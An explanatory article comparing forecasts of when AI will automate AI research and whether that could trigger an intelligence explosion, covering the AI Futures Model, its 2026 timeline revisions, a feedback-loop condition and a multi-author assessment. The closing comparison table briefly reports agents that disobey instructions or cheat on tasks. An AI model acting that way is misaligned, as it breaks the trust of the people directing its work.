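The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, turned a similar ordering into equations in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the model's three stages, AI first takes over coding, then takes over research taste, and finally improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, which the group defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

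The first stage ends with the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To predict when this will happen, the forecasters decide what time horizon an automated coder would need, then use METR's chart to estimate the "effective compute" required to reach it. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so a company can double it by using twice as many chips or by finding a method that needs half as many.

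The forecast date depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon takes as long as the one before, so two people who accept the same chart can get very different dates. If every doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 40 months. If the first takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the previous one, ten doublings take 26 months, and after 40 months the horizon would be infinite.

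After the first stage, coding labour is abundant, and the pace depends on how well the company chooses its experiments (its taste) and how many it can run. The model measures taste as a multiple of the median researcher's. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median taste. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.55, so an AI six standard deviations above the median would have nearly 14 times the median taste, and one at nine would have about 50 times.

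A survey of 12 people gives some support for this rule among humans. Their answers implied that taste grows about as much per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. Nobody can test the rule beyond the level of the best people, and the forecasters also limit how far taste can rise.

The forecast date of superintelligence is very sensitive to how much research taste AI systems gain with each doubling of effective compute. Other inputs could stretch the period between the automated coder and superintelligence to more than six and a half years. One is how much research would slow with a tenth of the experiment compute. Another is how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour and everything else unchanged. The forecasters' 90% interval for this is 2 to 201 times the normal pace. Near 2, an automated coder would make little difference until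 taste improved as well, while near 201, coding would be almost the only thing holding research back.

### The people who set the direction

The model averages the taste of a company's researchers. One critic objected that this understates the contribution of the best people, because they set the direction for everyone else.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, three with a taste of 3.7 and the rest at 1. The average is 1.008, so by that measure the three best people add less than 1% to the company's research. But if they choose the directions that all 1,000 follow, their taste affects every experiment. If an experiment's value depended equally on the taste of the person who chose the direction and that of the person who designed the test, the average experiment would be worth almost twice as much as without them.

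The forecasters replied that they had planned to replace the average but had run out of time. They thought a fully faithful version would be complicated, because it would have to track how much compute each person and AI system controls. The model also leaves out how human and AI taste might complement each other.

This flaw probably makes the second stage look too short. A company that already follows its best researchers' judgement gains little from an AI with the taste of a median researcher. The averaging matters less once AI systems surpass the best researchers, because the company could then use the AI systems' judgement for every experiment.

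### Three revisions in a year

The December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier *AI 2027* models did, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In 2026 they moved their dates earlier.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The group had shortened its estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one.

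A rough calculation shows how much these two changes matter. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, takes nine doublings, or 49 months at the old pace. Reaching one working year takes 7.4 doublings, or 31 months at the new pace. The difference is a year and a half, about as much as Kokotajlo's median moved. About half of it comes from his lowering the required horizon from three working years to one, a judgment that no measurement settles.

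The forecasters recognised this problem. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that using time horizon to forecast when an automated coder will arrive had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added a method based on AI companies' revenue and another, which they preferred, based on how much AI speeds up the companies' engineers.

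The preferred method extrapolates the part of the speed-up that AI adds, which is the speed-up minus one. If engineers work twice as fast with AI, that part is 1. If it doubles every six months, they will work three times as fast after six months, five times after a year and 17 times after two years. The forecasters follow this curve until it reaches the speed-up they expect from an automated coder. They still have to choose that end point, but they don't need to translate a benchmark of self-contained tasks into a company's everyday work.

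METR's November assessment of Anthropic led to a larger revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI alone was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by that month. They stress that this is a much larger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive. If labour and compute had equal weight and ρ were 0 in the formula for research output, AI would have to nearly triple the company's effective labour to speed up progress this much.

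The group now focuses on the "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the METR report, Kokotajlo had put even odds on this happening before 2029. Now all the forecasters expect it in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
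|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of AI research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's index of automated work | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only the runs of the full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

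The earliest date is the least convincing because it comes from runs that the forecasters had considered very unlikely. When most of a model's runs don't match what happened, the model may lack something important. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but could not reach a strong conclusion. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the model predicted slower progress. METR's own estimate of the acceleration was also very uncertain. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%.

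### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues do not divide progress into stages. They ask how strongly each generation of AI helps to produce the next. In what they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help researchers find better algorithms. The loop can speed up progress without more people or chips only if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

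The first term compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the term is about 1. Using Epoch AI's capabilities index, the economists estimate that the third term is 6.5, which means that algorithms must become roughly 15% more efficient to gain one point on the index. Because the first term is about 1, that takes about 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

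They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about what 9% a point compounds to over 16 points. At 15% a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, but they also expect the value of each point to rise. The 9% is an average over the whole period, so the latest points may already be worth more.

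They also suggest estimating the middle term from a company's budget. Older studies imply that one more point on the index is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of an agent. If running agents took up a tenth of the research budget, a point would then raise research effort by only 1.5–3%. To reach 15%, agents would have to take up at least half of the budget. No public data show their actual share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but that share could still be small if it started out tiny.

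Besides a lack of compute, the economists list two shortages that could weaken the loop: data, and human labour for tasks that agents can't do, perhaps because they lack taste. The most important shortage may change over time, so they expect growth spurts. Agents might rapidly improve code that takes little compute to check, while the design of the network, which takes a lot of compute to test, stays the same. By Amdahl's law, if half of a training run's computation lies in a part that agents can't improve, perfecting the other half saves at most 50% of the total.

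The loop also needs only a narrow kind of capability. AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other valuable work, so progress on AI benchmarks might accelerate while the wider economy changed little.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "reproduction number" to express a similar condition. The effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In this model, a company can cross the threshold before anyone sees progress speed up, and it can also progress quickly without crossing it. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled therefore doesn't show on its own that the loop sustains itself.

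### Four frictions and one uncertain number

On 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues published a longer assessment, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They think the evidence, though preliminary, suggests that automated research could set off an intelligence explosion. They consider it plausible that AI research will be fully automated within a few years, partly because METR's chart would reach tasks of several months by mid-2028 if its recent trend continued. Lifland and colleagues had stopped favouring a similar method in August.

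They estimate that the computing power OpenAI uses to run models could support about 20 million automated researchers. That computing power can produce about 10 trillion tokens a day, and agents on a set of AI research tasks used about 500,000 tokens to do up to eight hours of human work. The true number of researchers could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate also assumes that expert-level agents would need no more computing power than today's agents, and it leaves none for customers.

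Four frictions could stop such a workforce from causing an explosion: good ideas become harder to find, experiments and training need compute and data, some tasks may resist automation, and some processes take time. Chan and colleagues have a numerical estimate only for the first. They have no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much these would slow research. Training runs can last three months or more, although a company can keep improving a finished model with further training. Data may be less of a problem for AI research than for biology, because agents can generate their own attempts and test them quickly.

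The estimate for the first friction uses a number r, which compares the benefit of extra research labour with how quickly ideas become harder to find. If research is fully automated and r is above 1, each improvement in software adds enough automated labour to make the next one come sooner. Ho and Whitfill earlier put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. At the average of those estimates, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

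The result is very different if r is slightly below 1. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, and the same nine doublings take about seven and a half years. The 90% intervals for r in two of the three areas extend below 0.8. The estimates of r may also be too high, because the data come from years when compute grew quickly, and some of the gains credited to better software may have required the extra chips. They may instead be too low, because they mostly leave out improvements made after the main stage of training.

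r plays the same role as the "return to research" in Cunningham and colleagues' condition, which they put at about 1. Chan and colleagues assume that research is fully automated and that a 1% improvement in software then adds 1% to research labour, so the other two terms in the condition multiply to 1 and only the return to research matters. With Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, full automation would bring the loop to break-even, and progress would continue at a steady pace. With the average of 1.4 that Chan and colleagues use, progress would accelerate. The comparison is rough, because Cunningham and colleagues count compute as part of research effort and Chan and colleagues count only labour. Still, whether automated research leads to rapid progress or an explosion may depend on whether r is 1 or 1.4, and existing data aren't enough to tell which is right.

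### The four answers compared

Some accounts address a question only briefly, and dividing the interviewees' five obstacles between the first two columns required interpretation.

| Account | What limits the engineering | What limits the whole research job | What limits the pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen's interviews (2024) | Reliability and reasoning over long contexts | Open-ended planning, deep reasoning and novelty | Possibly compute and diminishing returns, which the interviews did not measure |
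| AI Futures Project (2025–2026) | How long a task agents can finish, or how much they speed up engineers | Research taste | Experiment compute and further gains in taste |
| Cunningham and colleagues (2026) | The cost of checking results | Human labour for tasks agents can't do, perhaps for lack of taste | Ideas that get harder to find, and shortages of compute or data |
| Chan and colleagues (2026) | Agents that disobey instructions, cheat or fail some tasks | Hard-to-automate tasks, not yet identified | Diminishing returns, compute, data and slow training runs |

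The AI Futures Project's forecasters read the columns from left to right, as stages with dates. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, all the limits operate at once and each weakens the loop gradually, so a company might never reach a clear point when the constraint shifts from coding to taste. Anthropic's experience fits this model better, since its research appears to have sped up substantially while people still did much of the engineering and chose most of the directions. But stages are easier to check against events, because a predicted date for the automated coder can turn out to be wrong.

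The three recent accounts are also less independent than they look. Tom Davidson co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, and the November update uses a simple model of his as another check on its dates. Cunningham works at METR, whose assessment of Anthropic was the largest influence on that update. Chan and colleagues rely on Cunningham's paper to judge that AI research has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion. If METR has overestimated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic, that error makes several of the 2027 dates too early.
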